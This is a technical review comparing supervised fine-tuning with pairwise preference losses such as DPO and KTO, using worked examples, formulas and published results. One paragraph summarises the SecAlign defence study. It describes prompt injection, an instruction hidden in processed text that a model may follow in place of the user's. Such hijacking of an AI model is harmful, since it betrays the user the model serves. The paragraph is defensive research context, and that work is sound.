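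It is less clear that the preserved gaps cause the better scores. Across 14 losses, those that reversed fewer pairs tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of −0.87. But when Wang and colleagues raised ρ from 1 to 2.5, their combined score rose from 57.1 to 61.6 while the share of reversed pairs also rose, from 5.7% to 9.4%. A sharper output distribution explains part of the gain, since rescaling the distribution-matching model's logits to the same average entropy closed a little under half of the gap.

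The experiment measures margins, but not the margin between y_w and y_l. The method uses no rejected responses and preserves the starting model's order. If the rejected response continues with one of the ten protected tokens, the penalty protects that token's lead over less likely tokens, even where a judge would have preferred those.

### Better data in place of a different loss

Many researchers believe that the choice of data matters more than the choice of loss. *Fixing It in Post* (2025), a comparison of training datasets, gives this as a reason for concentrating on SFT and attributes SFT's results largely to the structure and quality of the data mixture. But the study took this as a premise and did not test it against pairwise losses.

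Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, provide much better evidence. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through SFT, and used a reward model to sort five responses to each prompt from best to worst. They then ran DPO with different combinations. They also ran SFT on the best responses alone, and an online version of DPO in which the model in training generates the rejected responses. These are the results for prompts from UltraFeedback:

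| Preferred response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 12.7 | 46.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 58.6 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 59.4 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 58.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 61.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 58.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 |
| Best | The model's own | 37.6 | 58.0 |
| Best | None (SFT) | 35.8 | 57.1 |

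Changing the rejected response moved the win rate by at most 2.9 points, while changing the preferred response moved it by 10.7. In a separate test, Pan and colleagues kept the preferred responses the same and widened the quality gap by using worse rejected ones. This added only 0.8 to 1.4 points, while using better preferred responses at a similar gap added 7.1 to 8.7.

Most of these runs still include a rejected response, so they show only that its quality matters little. The SFT run tests whether a loss can do without one. On AlpacaEval 2, SFT gained 23.1 points, compared with 24.9 for online DPO, and it beat three of the four DPO runs with the same preferred responses. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, it scored below all four and trailed the best by 5.1 points. The case for SFT therefore depends on the benchmark. Pan and colleagues report only benchmark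 scores in their main results, so the margins between preferred and rejected responses are unknown.

They also explain why online DPO should resemble SFT. When β is small, the sigmoid in DPO's gradient is close to one half for every pair, so the gradient is roughly β/2 times the gradient of log p_w minus the gradient of log p_l. The gradient of log p_l averages to zero over the model's own samples, because probabilities sum to one however the parameters change. This leaves the SFT gradient, with a weak penalty for departing from the reference model.

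This result does not carry over to ordinary DPO, where the rejected responses are fixed in advance. Pan and colleagues show that the best model under the DPO loss multiplies the reference probability of each response by

(frequency among preferred responses / frequency among rejected responses)^(1/β)

up to normalisation. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the result is exactly the distribution of preferred responses, which is also the target of SFT. With β at 0.1, the exponent is 10. A response that is twice as common among the preferred responses as among the rejected ones then gets a factor of 1,024, where SFT would give it a factor of 2.

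Two other studies report that changing the training data closed gaps that researchers had blamed on SFT. Both compare SFT with reinforcement learning, which also learns from failed attempts. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trained models on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and an arithmetic card game. After SFT on bare answers, a Qwen model solved 98% of familiar Sokoban puzzles but none in which the prompt renamed the four moves. When the researchers showed it the new names but scored it by the old ones, it solved 93%, so it had learned to ignore that part of the prompt. Training with varied names for the moves raised success on renamed puzzles to 84–92%. Adding written-out reasoning raised it to 97–100%, and the model solved 40% of the hardest puzzles, compared with 10% for reinforcement learning.

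*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap in generalization between reinforcement learning and SFT mainly to the number of solutions used in training. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems had used eight attempts per problem, while SFT had seen one correct solution. Giving SFT a matching number of correct solutions, about 39,000, brought its performance almost level with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks outside mathematics. Adding about 98,000 incorrect solutions closed the remaining gap, and mixing solutions from two models put SFT ahead. A pairwise loss would have trained the model against those incorrect solutions, but imitating them helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that many of them contain correct intermediate steps.

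These results are good evidence that plain SFT often underperforms because its data is poor. They are weaker evidence that rejected responses are unnecessary, because much of the data came from models that reinforcement learning had already improved. Lin and colleagues took their written-out reasoning from such a model and discarded the wrong answers. In the other study, 90% of the best mixture was output from the model trained with reinforcement learning. SFT on these samples passed on what the earlier models had learned from failure. Both studies report task performance but not the margin between preferred and rejected responses.

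SFT also cannot, with any choice of data, give a bad answer a lower target probability than other answers missing from the data. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, describe any loss on tokens by the target probabilities towards which it drives the model. The gradient on a logit is the model's probability minus the target. For SFT, the target is the share of training examples that continue with that token, so better data can spread the target over several good answers. But the lowest target it can give a bad answer is zero, and every answer missing from the data already has a target of zero.

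For the four answers above, with a Bradley-Terry loss on the free scores, their formula gives targets of 0.8 for the preferred answer and −0.3 for the rejected one, y_l. The other two answers have their current probabilities as targets, so the loss does not change their scores. The negative target lowers the score of y_l specifically, and a dataset cannot reproduce it because no answer can make up less than 0% of the training examples.

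## The view that nothing holds the rejected response down

A prompt has so many possible responses that making one more probable hardly constrains any other. Some researchers think this is why SFT fails to suppress rejected responses, but it explains only why the probability of y_l might not fall. A more serious problem is that training on y_w can raise the probability of y_l, sometimes faster than that of y_w, because the responses share parameters.

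### The number of possible responses

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) makes the counting argument in a study of prompt injection, an attack that hides an instruction in a web page or other text that a model processes. The preferred response, y_w, follows the user's instruction, and the rejected response, y_l, follows the hidden one. Earlier defences ran SFT on the preferred responses alone, following a method that works well for classifiers. A classifier has only a few possible labels, so raising the probability of the right label almost always lowers the probabilities of the wrong ones. A language model with a vocabulary of V tokens has V^L possible responses of length L, or about 10⁴⁵⁰ for 32,000 tokens and a length of 100. If y_w gained a probability of 0.01 and all the other responses lost equal amounts, y_l would lose less than 10⁻⁴⁵².

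Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that encouraging y_w and discouraging y_l are only loosely connected, so the loss has to do both explicitly. In their tests, SFT lowered the average log-probability of y_l only to −140, compared with −300 after pairwise training.

The count exaggerates the problem, though, because nearly all of the 10⁴⁵⁰ sequences are gibberish to which the model gives almost no probability. The downward push on y_l depends on its own probability, not on how many such sequences exist. The argument also concerns the level of y_l rather than the margin. In the free-score model of the previous section, the margin grows at every step, whether there are ten possible responses or 10⁴⁵⁰.

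Counting whole responses also hides how much two responses can have in common. In *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models*, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, where the right and wrong answers differ only in the last token. They point out that SFT on the right answer may leave the wrong last token quite likely.

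Suppose the model writes the shared opening with probability 0.1, then chooses the right ending with probability 0.4 and the wrong one with probability 0.6. The right answer has probability 0.04 and the wrong one 0.06. If SFT raises the opening's probability to 0.8 and changes the endings' probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the right answer has probability 0.48 and the wrong one 0.32. The wrong answer is now more than five times as probable, but the log-probability margin has risen from −0.41 to 0.41. The shared tokens raise both answers' log probabilities equally, so they cancel in the margin. Only two continuations are plausible at the last token, so SFT works there much as it does in a classifier. A rise in log π(y_l|x) therefore does not show that SFT has failed to separate two responses.

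### When responses share parameters

SFT can fail to separate the two responses when their scores depend on shared features instead of being free. Here, each response y has a list of numbers φ(y), which might record its length, its politeness or whether it contains a list. Its score is θ · φ(y), the sum of these numbers weighted by the model's parameters θ. Probabilities are again proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The preferred and rejected responses have features φ_w and φ_l, and E[φ] is the average of φ over the responses the model produces.

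The quantity that SFT raises is

log π(y_w|x) = θ · φ_w − log(sum over all y of exp(θ · φ(y)))

The derivative of the first term is φ_w and that of the logarithm of the sum is E[φ], so one SFT step with learning rate η adds η(φ_w − E[φ]) to the parameters. The margin is θ · (φ_w − φ_l), because both log-probabilities contain the same sum. One SFT step therefore changes the margin by

η (φ_w − φ_l) · (φ_w − E[φ])

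The Bradley-Terry loss on the same scores gives a different step. Let g be the probability that the model gives to the wrong verdict. The step adds ηg(φ_w − φ_l) to the parameters and changes the margin by

η g |φ_w − φ_l|²

A squared length cannot be negative, so a pairwise step widens the margin unless the two responses have identical features. (DPO multiplies the change by β and computes g from the relative margin.) The SFT formula has no such square. SFT moves the parameters in the direction from what the model usually writes to y_w, and φ_l does not affect that direction. If y_l lies further in that direction than y_w, it gains more than y_w does.

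Suppose a model usually gives very short answers, and a judge prefers a moderately detailed answer to a rambling one. SFT on the detailed answer increases the weight on length. The rambling answer is longer, so its score rises more than the detailed answer's.

If each response has its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others, the SFT formula becomes η(1 − p_w + p_l), the result from the previous section, where SFT always widened the margin. That guarantee holds only if each response has its own parameter, which isn't true of any language model.

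It helps to measure how much y_l has in common with y_w. Let m be the average features of all responses other than y_w, weighted by their probabilities, and let d = φ_w − m be what distinguishes y_w from them. Then define

κ = (φ_l − m) · d / |d|²

If κ is 0, y_l has no more of this distinguishing quality than the average alternative. If κ is 1, it has as much as y_w itself, and if κ is above 1, it has more. A small SFT step changes

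- log π(y_l|x) by η(1 − p_w)|d|²(κ − p_w)
- the margin by η(1 − p_w)|d|²(1 − κ)

This leaves three possibilities for any single step:

| κ | Log-probability of y_l | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Falls | Grows |
| Between 0 and 1 | Rises while p_w is below κ, falls once p_w is above it | Grows |
| Above 1 | Rises | Shrinks |

The previous section's argument for SFT holds in the first two rows but fails in the third. The value of κ changes during training as probability shifts between the alternatives, so a pair can move from one row to another.

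*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyzes a case with one-token answers, in which M tokens are equally likely and each has its own parameters. The gradients of log π(y_w|x) and log π(y_l|x) point in partly opposite directions. Here κ is 0, and a step that raises log π(y_w|x) by M − 1 units lowers log π(y_l|x) by one unit. When M is 2, log π(y_l|x) falls as fast as log π(y_w|x) rises, but when M is 50, it falls only 1/49 as fast.

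The pairwise formula guarantees that the margin between the two responses grows, but not that the log-probability of y_w rises. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports DPO training of GPT-2 Medium, a small and old model, on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset. Between epoch 1 and epoch 1,000, the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3. The average margin grew from 11.7 to 128.6 only because the rejected responses fell much further, from −258.9 to −436.9.

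### An optimum with the wrong order

A model with one parameter, t, shows how badly SFT can go wrong when κ is above 1. The preferred response scores t, the rejected response scores 3t, and eight other responses always score 0. At t = 0, each of the ten responses has a probability of 0.10.

The preferred response has a feature value of 1, which is above the model's average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.4, so SFT raises t. The first step changes the margin by η × (1 − 3) × (1 − 0.4) = −1.2η, which immediately makes the rejected response more likely than the preferred one. A pairwise step would lower t instead. In this example, κ starts at 4.

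SFT stops when the average feature value equals that of y_w, which means p_w + 3p_l = 1. Substituting the probabilities gives

e^t + 3e^(3t) = e^t + e^(3t) + 8

and hence e^(3t) = 4, or t = 0.462.

| | t = 0 | t = 0.2 | t = 0.462 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of y_w | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.117 | 0.088 |
| Probability of y_l | 0.100 | 0.165 | 0.294 | 0.652 |
| Probability of each other response | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
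| SFT loss | 2.303 | 2.202 | 2.147 | 2.428 |
| Margin | 0 | −0.400 | −0.924 | −2.000 |

The loss is lowest at t = 0.462, where the model writes the rejected response about two and a half times as often as the preferred one. Training for longer, or on more copies of the same preferred response, would not help, because this value of t already minimizes the SFT loss. The last column shows that SFT does eventually hold y_l down, because beyond the optimum y_l grows at the expense of y_w and the loss rises. But SFT opposes y_l only once its growth starts to reduce the probability of y_w, and by then y_l is already much more likely than y_w.

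A model with enough additional features could fit y_w and avoid this result. Suppose a second parameter, u, affects only the preferred response, so that y_w scores t + u. SFT can then increase u without limit and bring p_w arbitrarily close to 1, the ideal optimum that Yin and colleagues describe. Because large language models have billions of parameters, one might expect them to avoid the result easily.

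SFT can lower the margin on the way to that optimum. With both parameters starting at 0, the first SFT step lowers the margin by 0.3η, because the change in t reduces it more than the change in u increases it. At a learning rate of 0.1, y_l stays ahead for about seven steps, until both responses have a probability of 0.19. The probability of y_l peaks at about 0.21 some six steps later, then declines as the probability of y_w approaches 1. Stopping after five steps would therefore give a lower SFT loss but a worse margin than at the start.

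Even at the end, t settles where e^(3t) = 4, as before, so the rejected response remains four times as probable as each of the other eight. When the model does not write y_w, it writes y_l a third of the time, compared with a ninth before training.

The escape also depends on a feature that belongs to one particular answer. Learning that feature amounts to memorising the answer, which does not help on a new prompt. On a new prompt, the probabilities of the better and worse answers change only through features those answers share with the training data.

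### How one update spreads to similar responses

In a real network, the features are not fixed lists of numbers, but for a small training step the same reasoning applies with gradients in their place. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of one step on any other response into three factors:

change in log π(y|x) ≈ −η × A × K × G

G is the difference between the model's token probabilities and the text it is training on, and it sets the size and direction of the update. K compares the gradients of the trained response with those of the observed one, which measures how similarly the model treats the two. A converts changes in token scores into changes in log-probability, accounting for normalisation.

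Their first illustration is a classifier for handwritten digits. A training step on a picture of a 4 raises the probability of the label "4" for that picture. It also raises that probability for pictures of a 9, which look similar, but hardly changes it for pictures of a 0. By the same mechanism, a training step on one response to a prompt also raises the probability of similar responses to that prompt.

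To test this on language models, Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on 5,000 preferred responses from HH-RLHF and, separately, from UltraFeedback, using six models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. After every 25 updates, they measured the log-probabilities of many kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts. The log-probability of the rejected response rose slightly and later fell, as Ren's thesis reports for similar responses in general. The log-probabilities of paraphrases of the preferred response, and even of unrelated English sentences, followed the same pattern.

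They attribute the turn to G, which shrinks as the model learns y_w and so weakens the upward pull on similar responses until the downward pressure from normalisation dominates. This can't be the whole explanation, because G multiplies the downward pressure too. The linear model suggests that y_l rises at first because it resembles y_w more than the model's average output does, and begins to fall once training has made the average output just as similar to y_w, as happened in the example with two parameters.

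In the linear model, the turn comes when p_w passes κ. A long response with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ would never reach κ. But a language model normalises its probabilities at every token, and token probabilities of 0.5 or 0.9 are common. This may be why the turn came within a few epochs.

When Ren and Sutherland paired a prompt with the preferred response to a different training prompt, the log-probability of this mismatched response kept rising throughout SFT. SFT raises it because the response is similar to the correct one, and raises it again whenever the model trains on the prompt it actually answers. They suggest this as a cause of some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another. The log-probability of a rejected response could keep rising in the same way if the response resembles preferred responses elsewhere in the dataset.

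In these experiments, responses written by ChatGPT also strongly influenced one another whatever they meant, even when a reader would not have considered them similar. Ren also found that the probabilities of preferred responses to other prompts, taken from the test set, began to fall later than those of generic English sentences, as one would expect if similar style helps keep probabilities up. So if one chat model writes both responses in a pair, much of what SFT learns from y_w will also apply to y_l.

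The formula is accurate only for small steps, and adding up its effects over a whole training run requires the relative influence of one example on another to stay fairly stable. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) extends this approach to a theorem about alignment under SFT, but its proofs also use the small-step approximation, and its results on interactions between examples need a further assumption about the kernel K. How much the probability of y_l rises in practice therefore has to be measured.

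### What happens to rejected responses in practice

In early measurements from 2024, Hong and colleagues trained a small model, OPT-350M, on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF and tracked the rejected responses in each batch. The log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses rose, and the rejected responses were sometimes more probable.

They attribute the rise in y_l's log-probability to the lack of a penalty in the SFT loss, but a missing penalty can only explain why it did not fall. Their observation that SFT guided the model towards dialogue explains more. OPT-350M had learned to predict text of all kinds, and both responses in a pair are turns in a conversation with an assistant, so most of what distinguished y_w from the model's usual output was equally true of y_l. SFT may not be why some rejected responses had higher log-probabilities than the preferred ones, since a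 response can start with the higher log-probability simply because it is shorter.

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, saw the same rise in Llama-2-70B-Chat, a chat-trained model 200 times as large. They had it write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems, and paired solutions that reached the correct answer with ones that did not. SFT on the correct solutions also raised the log-probabilities of the incorrect ones, and the log-probabilities of the two groups stayed close together. When they trained on the dataset's human-written solutions instead, the gap was slightly bigger, but the model's own correct solutions barely became more probable.

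The probability of incorrect solutions also rose in the 70-billion-parameter model, despite its far greater capacity to distinguish them from correct ones. Part of the rise may come from Pang and colleagues' sampling temperature of 0.8, which favours tokens that are already likely under the model. SFT on such samples makes those tokens even more likely, and incorrect solutions sampled in the same way contain many of them.

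SFT on the correct solutions reached 65.2% accuracy on the test problems, up from 55.6% before training. A pairwise loss with an added SFT term reached 73.1% after one round on the same pairs. Pang and colleagues suggest that the rising probability of incorrect solutions may explain the difference. That rise cannot be the only factor, because DPO without the SFT term kept widening the margin and reached only 61.8%.

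Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained Mistral-7B on 6,615 school science questions with their correct answers, then measured log-likelihood per character on unseen test questions. The correct answers became more likely, as in both earlier studies, but the most likely wrong answer became slightly less likely, whereas those studies had found a rise. Irrelevant answers and unrelated text also became less likely. SFT therefore widened the margin on new questions, but mostly by raising the likelihood of the correct answer, and accuracy rose only from 60% to 66%.

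Hamdan and Yuret also trained a second copy of the model on wrong answers alone. They scored each option by its log-likelihood under the first copy minus its log-likelihood under the second, which raised accuracy to 81%. The second copy learned to recognise plausible wrong answers without training on any correct ones. This suggests that wrong answers contain information that SFT on correct answers does not extract. Some of that information may concern how test writers phrase wrong options in multiple-choice questions, which would be of little use elsewhere. The two-copy model also can't easily generate text, so the gain applies only to choosing between given answers.

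Whether the probability of y_l rises or falls seems to depend on what the two responses share that the model hasn't yet learned. In the OPT pilot, they shared a whole style of conversation, and the probability of y_l rose. In the science questions, the answers were direct alternatives a few words long, so they shared little, and the probability of y_l fell slightly. In the prompt-injection study, the rejected response answered a different instruction, and SFT lowered its probability, though much less than pairwise training did.

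## How the outcome depends on the prompts and responses sampled

A preference dataset is a sample of prompts, model-written responses, and pairings of those responses. How these are sampled affects SFT on preferred responses in ways that it does not affect a pairwise loss. A loss that contains only one response needs a baseline for each prompt, which the second response in a pair would supply. The SFT loss is also lowest when the model matches the distribution of preferred responses, so common responses stay common even if better ones exist.

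### The baseline that a pair supplies

The prompt term β log Z(x), which cancels in DPO, remains in a one-sided loss. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, rearrange the implicit reward in a way that makes the consequence easy to see:

β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = r(x, y) − β log Z(x)

The left side is positive only when the reward is greater than β log Z(x), a threshold set by the rewards of the reference model's own responses. The best model under the RLHF objective therefore makes a response more probable than the reference model does only if the response's reward exceeds this threshold.

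Suppose β is 1 and a prompt has three possible responses. A judge compares the two less common ones. The bar is 0.84.

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Best probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual answer | 1 | 0.80 | 0.941 |
| Preferred (y_w) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.043 |
| Rejected (y_l) | −1 | 0.10 | 0.016 |

The preferred response y_w should lose more than half of its probability, because it was preferred only over a worse response. The Bradley-Terry loss allows this, whereas SFT and the one-sided loss both raise the probability of y_w. This amounts to assuming that every preferred response is good enough, given its prompt, to deserve a higher probability.

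One could estimate the normaliser Z(x) by sampling. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) does this for a related method, which multiplies a base model's probabilities by a weight for each response. If the samples come from the base model, the estimate is their average weight. Estimates from 4 samples per problem, made during training, worked about as well as estimates from 128 samples made in advance. For the implicit reward, however, the weight is exp(r/β). With β at 0.1, a response with reward 1 has about 22,000 times the weight of one with reward 0, so a few samples could easily miss the responses that determine Z(x). Estimating Z(x) this way also requires a score for every sample, and a file of preferred responses contains no scores.

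Many datasets have no pairs at all, only single responses with a rating. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, point out that such data is naturally more abundant. KTO, a loss for single responses labelled desirable or undesirable, compares each response's log-ratio to the reference model with a baseline:

z₀ = average of log [π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x)] over the model's own responses y′

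This is the KL divergence from the reference model. Computing it separately for each prompt would again cancel the prompt term at the optimum, because the log-ratio of y and the average log-ratio both contain −log Z(x). The average log-ratio over the model's responses would take the place of the log-ratio of y_l.

Sampling during training is slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues instead take a small batch, match each prompt with the response to the next prompt, and average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs. They use this average as the baseline, or zero if it is negative. Log-ratios of 0.6, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, for example, give a baseline of 0.3 for all four prompts. They avoid the correctly matched responses because people often chose those for being unusually good or bad.

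The shortcut gives one number for the whole batch, so differences between prompts remain. Adding a prompt-only term to the reward leaves the Bradley-Terry preferences unchanged, but Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that it can change the values KTO assigns if the baseline stays fixed.

Even this rough baseline helped in their experiments. Removing it lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.5% to 49.5%, and on the reasoning benchmark BBH from 52.6% to 49.0%. Scores on two other benchmarks hardly changed. But the baseline affects only how strongly a response counts. KTO always pushes a desirable response up, so it would push up y_w in the table if a developer had labelled it desirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues label every preferred response desirable when they convert preference pairs, and they call this assumption naive.

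### Losses that respond to the level of the scores

Prompt terms can also matter when a loss contains both responses but scores them separately. Take the loss −log sigmoid(r_w) − log sigmoid(−r_l), which wants r_w high and r_l low but never compares them. For two prompts whose scores differ only by a constant, it gives very different pushes:

| Scores of y_w and y_l | Separate loss: push on y_w, y_l | Bradley-Terry loss: push on y_w, y_l |
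|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | +0.05, −0.88 | +0.27, −0.27 |
| −2 and −3 | +0.88, −0.05 | +0.27, −0.27 |

Much of the separate loss's gradient moves both scores towards zero, which does nothing for their order.

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compares four pairwise losses with four that score each response separately, after tuning each loss. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the pairwise losses had win rates of 19.0% to 21.5% on Arena-Hard, and the others had 13.5% to 17.3%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the two groups overlapped. On an easier summarisation task, nearly all the methods had win rates above 90%.

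They suggest that separate losses use up model capacity on removing prompt-specific offsets, which matters most when a task is neither very easy nor very hard for the model. In a toy experiment that supports this, they trained tiny networks to rank pairs of numbers, and in some runs added 0.9 to both numbers for half of the prompts. All the losses ranked equally well without the offset. With it, the pairwise losses did better in networks of three hidden units, but the gap closed in networks of more than four. This is decent evidence that prompt-specific offsets can do harm, but it doesn't measure the harm to SFT, because all four separate losses penalise the rejected response, unlike SFT.

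### The distribution that supervised fine-tuning copies

SFT's dependence on the sampled responses has an exact form. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, assume that both responses to a prompt are independent draws from the same model, with probabilities q(y|x). Let a(y) be the average chance that a judge prefers y to another draw from q. A response can enter the pair as either of the two draws, so the probability that it ends up as the winner is

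2 × q(y|x) × a(y)

Each pair has one winner and one loser, so the average of a(y) is one half and these probabilities add up to one. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the SFT loss is lowest when the model's distribution equals this one, called the SFT target.

Since a(y) is at most 1, one round of SFT on winners can at most double a response's probability, however good the response is. The target also has a simple margin:

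log [q(y_w|x) / q(y_l|x)] + log [a(y_w) / a(y_l)]

The first part is the margin of the model that generated the data, which the judge's verdicts do not affect. The second part is what SFT gains from the preferences.

Suppose a model writes a better response 10% of the time and a worse one 90% of the time. We sample two responses for each pair, and the judge always prefers the better one, picking at random if they are identical. Both are the worse response in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs, and the worse response necessarily wins these. The SFT target is therefore 19% for the better response and 81% for the worse one. Training to this target raises the margin from −2.20 to −1.45, but the model still writes the worse response more than four times as often as the better one.

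Changing how often the model samples the better response changes the result, even though the judge stays the same:

| Better response in the samples | Better response after SFT | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | −2.20 | −1.45 |
| 30% | 51% | −0.85 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 75% | 0 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 99% | 2.20 | 4.60 |

With a pairwise loss on the same data, pairs of identical responses have no effect on training, because a response's margin over itself is always zero. In the 18% of pairs that contain both responses, the better one is always preferred, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and no finite margin minimizes it. If the judge preferred the better response only 90% of the time, the DPO loss with β at 0.1 would be minimized at a relative margin of about 22, which corresponds to a raw margin near 20, compared with −1.57 for SFT.

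The pairwise loss achieves this by ignoring how often the model produces each response, so choosing the model with the lower loss can mean choosing the one with the lower win rate. Zhang and Ranganath give an example with three possible responses to a prompt and β = 1. The original model gives the best, middle and worst responses probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. One new model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.07 and 0.33, and another gives them 0.56, 0.43 and 0.01. The first new model has the lower DPO loss, 0.59 against 0.64, even though it produces the worst response a third of the time. Its win rate over the original model is slightly lower, 69% against just over 70%, and it is slightly further from the original in KL divergence.

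### The win rate of the copied distribution

Zhang and Ranganath's Theorem 5.1 gives the win rate of the SFT target over the model that wrote the data:

win rate = 0.5 + 2 × variance of a(y)

The variance is over responses drawn from q, and the theorem averages it over prompts. The proof uses a(y), the probability that a response y beats a fresh draw from q. The SFT target produces y with probability 2 × q(y|x) × a(y), so the win rate is twice the average of a(y)² under q. Since a(y) averages 1/2 under q, the average of a(y)² is the variance plus 1/4, and doubling this gives the formula.

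In the 10% example, a is 0.95 for the better response and 0.45 for the worse one. The variance of a is 0.0225, and the win rate is 54.5%.

According to the formula, SFT raises the win rate most on prompts whose sampled responses differ clearly in quality, and does not raise it on prompts whose responses are all equally good or equally bad. If half of the prompts were of the second kind and the rest were like the example, the overall win rate would be only 52.25%. This is why Zhang and Ranganath recommend collecting more varied responses for SFT.

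They prove that the win rate must stay below 100% if the model can produce three or more responses. The ceiling is in fact much lower. The win rate is the chance that the winner of two draws beats a third. With a perfectly consistent judge and no ties, the winner loses only when the third draw is the best of the three, which happens one time in three. One round of SFT on the winners of pairs therefore cannot beat the original model more than two thirds of the time. (This limit applies when the original model wrote the responses. Responses from a stronger model can take SFT further, which fits Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the preferred responses matters so much.)

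A stricter filter raises the ceiling. Let f(y) be the average chance that a drawn response y passes the filter and enters the training data. Theorem 5.2 says

win rate = 0.5 + covariance of f(y) and a(y) / average of f(y)

again averaged over prompts. Keeping every winner makes f equal to a, which gives back Theorem 5.1. Suppose that the developer instead discards pairs of identical responses. In the example, f is then 0.9 for the better response and 0 for the worse one, and the win rate rises from 54.5% to 95%. SFT now aims at the better response alone and misses 100% only because the original model sometimes writes it too. Long responses are seldom identical, but pairs of about equal quality are common, and a judge who must choose will still name a winner. Whether the dataset keeps such pairs can matter more than the loss.

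Zhang and Ranganath tested these predictions on Pythia-2.8b, an open language model, using Anthropic's dialogue dataset and OpenAssistant. They first trained the model on all the responses in a dataset, preferred and rejected, so that its own responses would be distributed roughly like those in the pairs. They then trained a judge model, relabelled the pairs with its preferences, and used the same judge to measure win rates. Because they knew the judge's preferences, they could calculate the win rate that each method should reach in theory.

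On OpenAssistant, SFT performed about as predicted, and so did DPO with strong regularisation (a large β). RLHF and weakly regularised DPO did worse than predicted. Depending on β, RLHF's win rates ranged from 58% to 67% on OpenAssistant and from 55% to 70% on Anthropic's data. RLHF did worse with the true judge than with a learned reward model. Across many variants of RLHF, the final training loss predicted the win rate better than the choice of β did, so Zhang and Ranganath attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of optimisation.

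The result counts in SFT's favour, because reaching a lower target may be more useful than missing a higher one. But a low prediction is easier to match. Each win rate also comes from only 100 prompts, and the responses were judged by a model the same size as the trained model rather than by people.

### Repeating the filter

A defender of SFT could also object that the developer can run more rounds, each time sampling new pairs from the fine-tuned model, having the judge choose the winners, and running SFT on them. In the example, the worse response wins only when it is drawn twice, so each round squares its share of the model's responses.

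| Rounds of SFT | Share of the worse response | Margin | Win rate over the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | −2.20 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 0.810 | −1.45 | 54.5% |
| 2 | 0.656 | −0.65 | 62.2% |
| 3 | 0.430 | 0.28 | 73.5% |
| 4 | 0.185 | 1.48 | 85.7% |

The margin becomes positive in the third round and then grows without limit. Drawing more responses per round also increases the margin. With 16 draws, the worse response is selected only if all 16 draws produce it, so one round reduces its share to 18.5%. With the 10 to 30 draws that Lambert describes for rejection sampling, one round would raise the better response's share from 10% to between 65% and 96%, provided the judge always recognises it.

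*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version. The motivating case is image generation, where users pick a favourite from several candidates and later models train on the favourites. Users choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, extended to more than two candidates. Each round raises the average of exp(r) by at least an amount proportional to the variance of exp(r). If the original model gives some probability to responses with the highest reward it can reach, the process converges to those responses alone.

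With a very large number of candidates, each round multiplies a response's probability by exp(r) and renormalises. After t rounds the factor is exp(t × r), and the resulting distribution is the exact solution of the RLHF objective with β = 1/t, so ten rounds correspond to β = 0.1. Repeated SFT can therefore reach the model that DPO is designed to produce, without any rejected response in the loss. Rejected responses still have an effect, because the model generates them less often after each round and fewer enter the next dataset. The claim that SFT does not enforce a margin therefore applies only to SFT on a fixed dataset.

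Repeating the process requires new samples and preference judgments every round. It reduces variety and can't promote a response that the original model never produces. Mixing in reference data at every round, which Ferbach and colleagues also analyse, limits both the loss of variety and the margin. If half of the training data in the example came from the original model in every round, the worse response's share would settle at 68% and the margin at −0.77.

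Errors in judgement also accumulate. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), an image model trained on honest users' choices produced more and more pictures of aeroplanes, the users' favourite class. When some of the choices were adversarial, adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) considers users whose tastes shift towards what the model shows them. Training only on their choices amplifies whichever response had an early advantage until it dominates, but including a large enough share of reference data leads to a single stable outcome.

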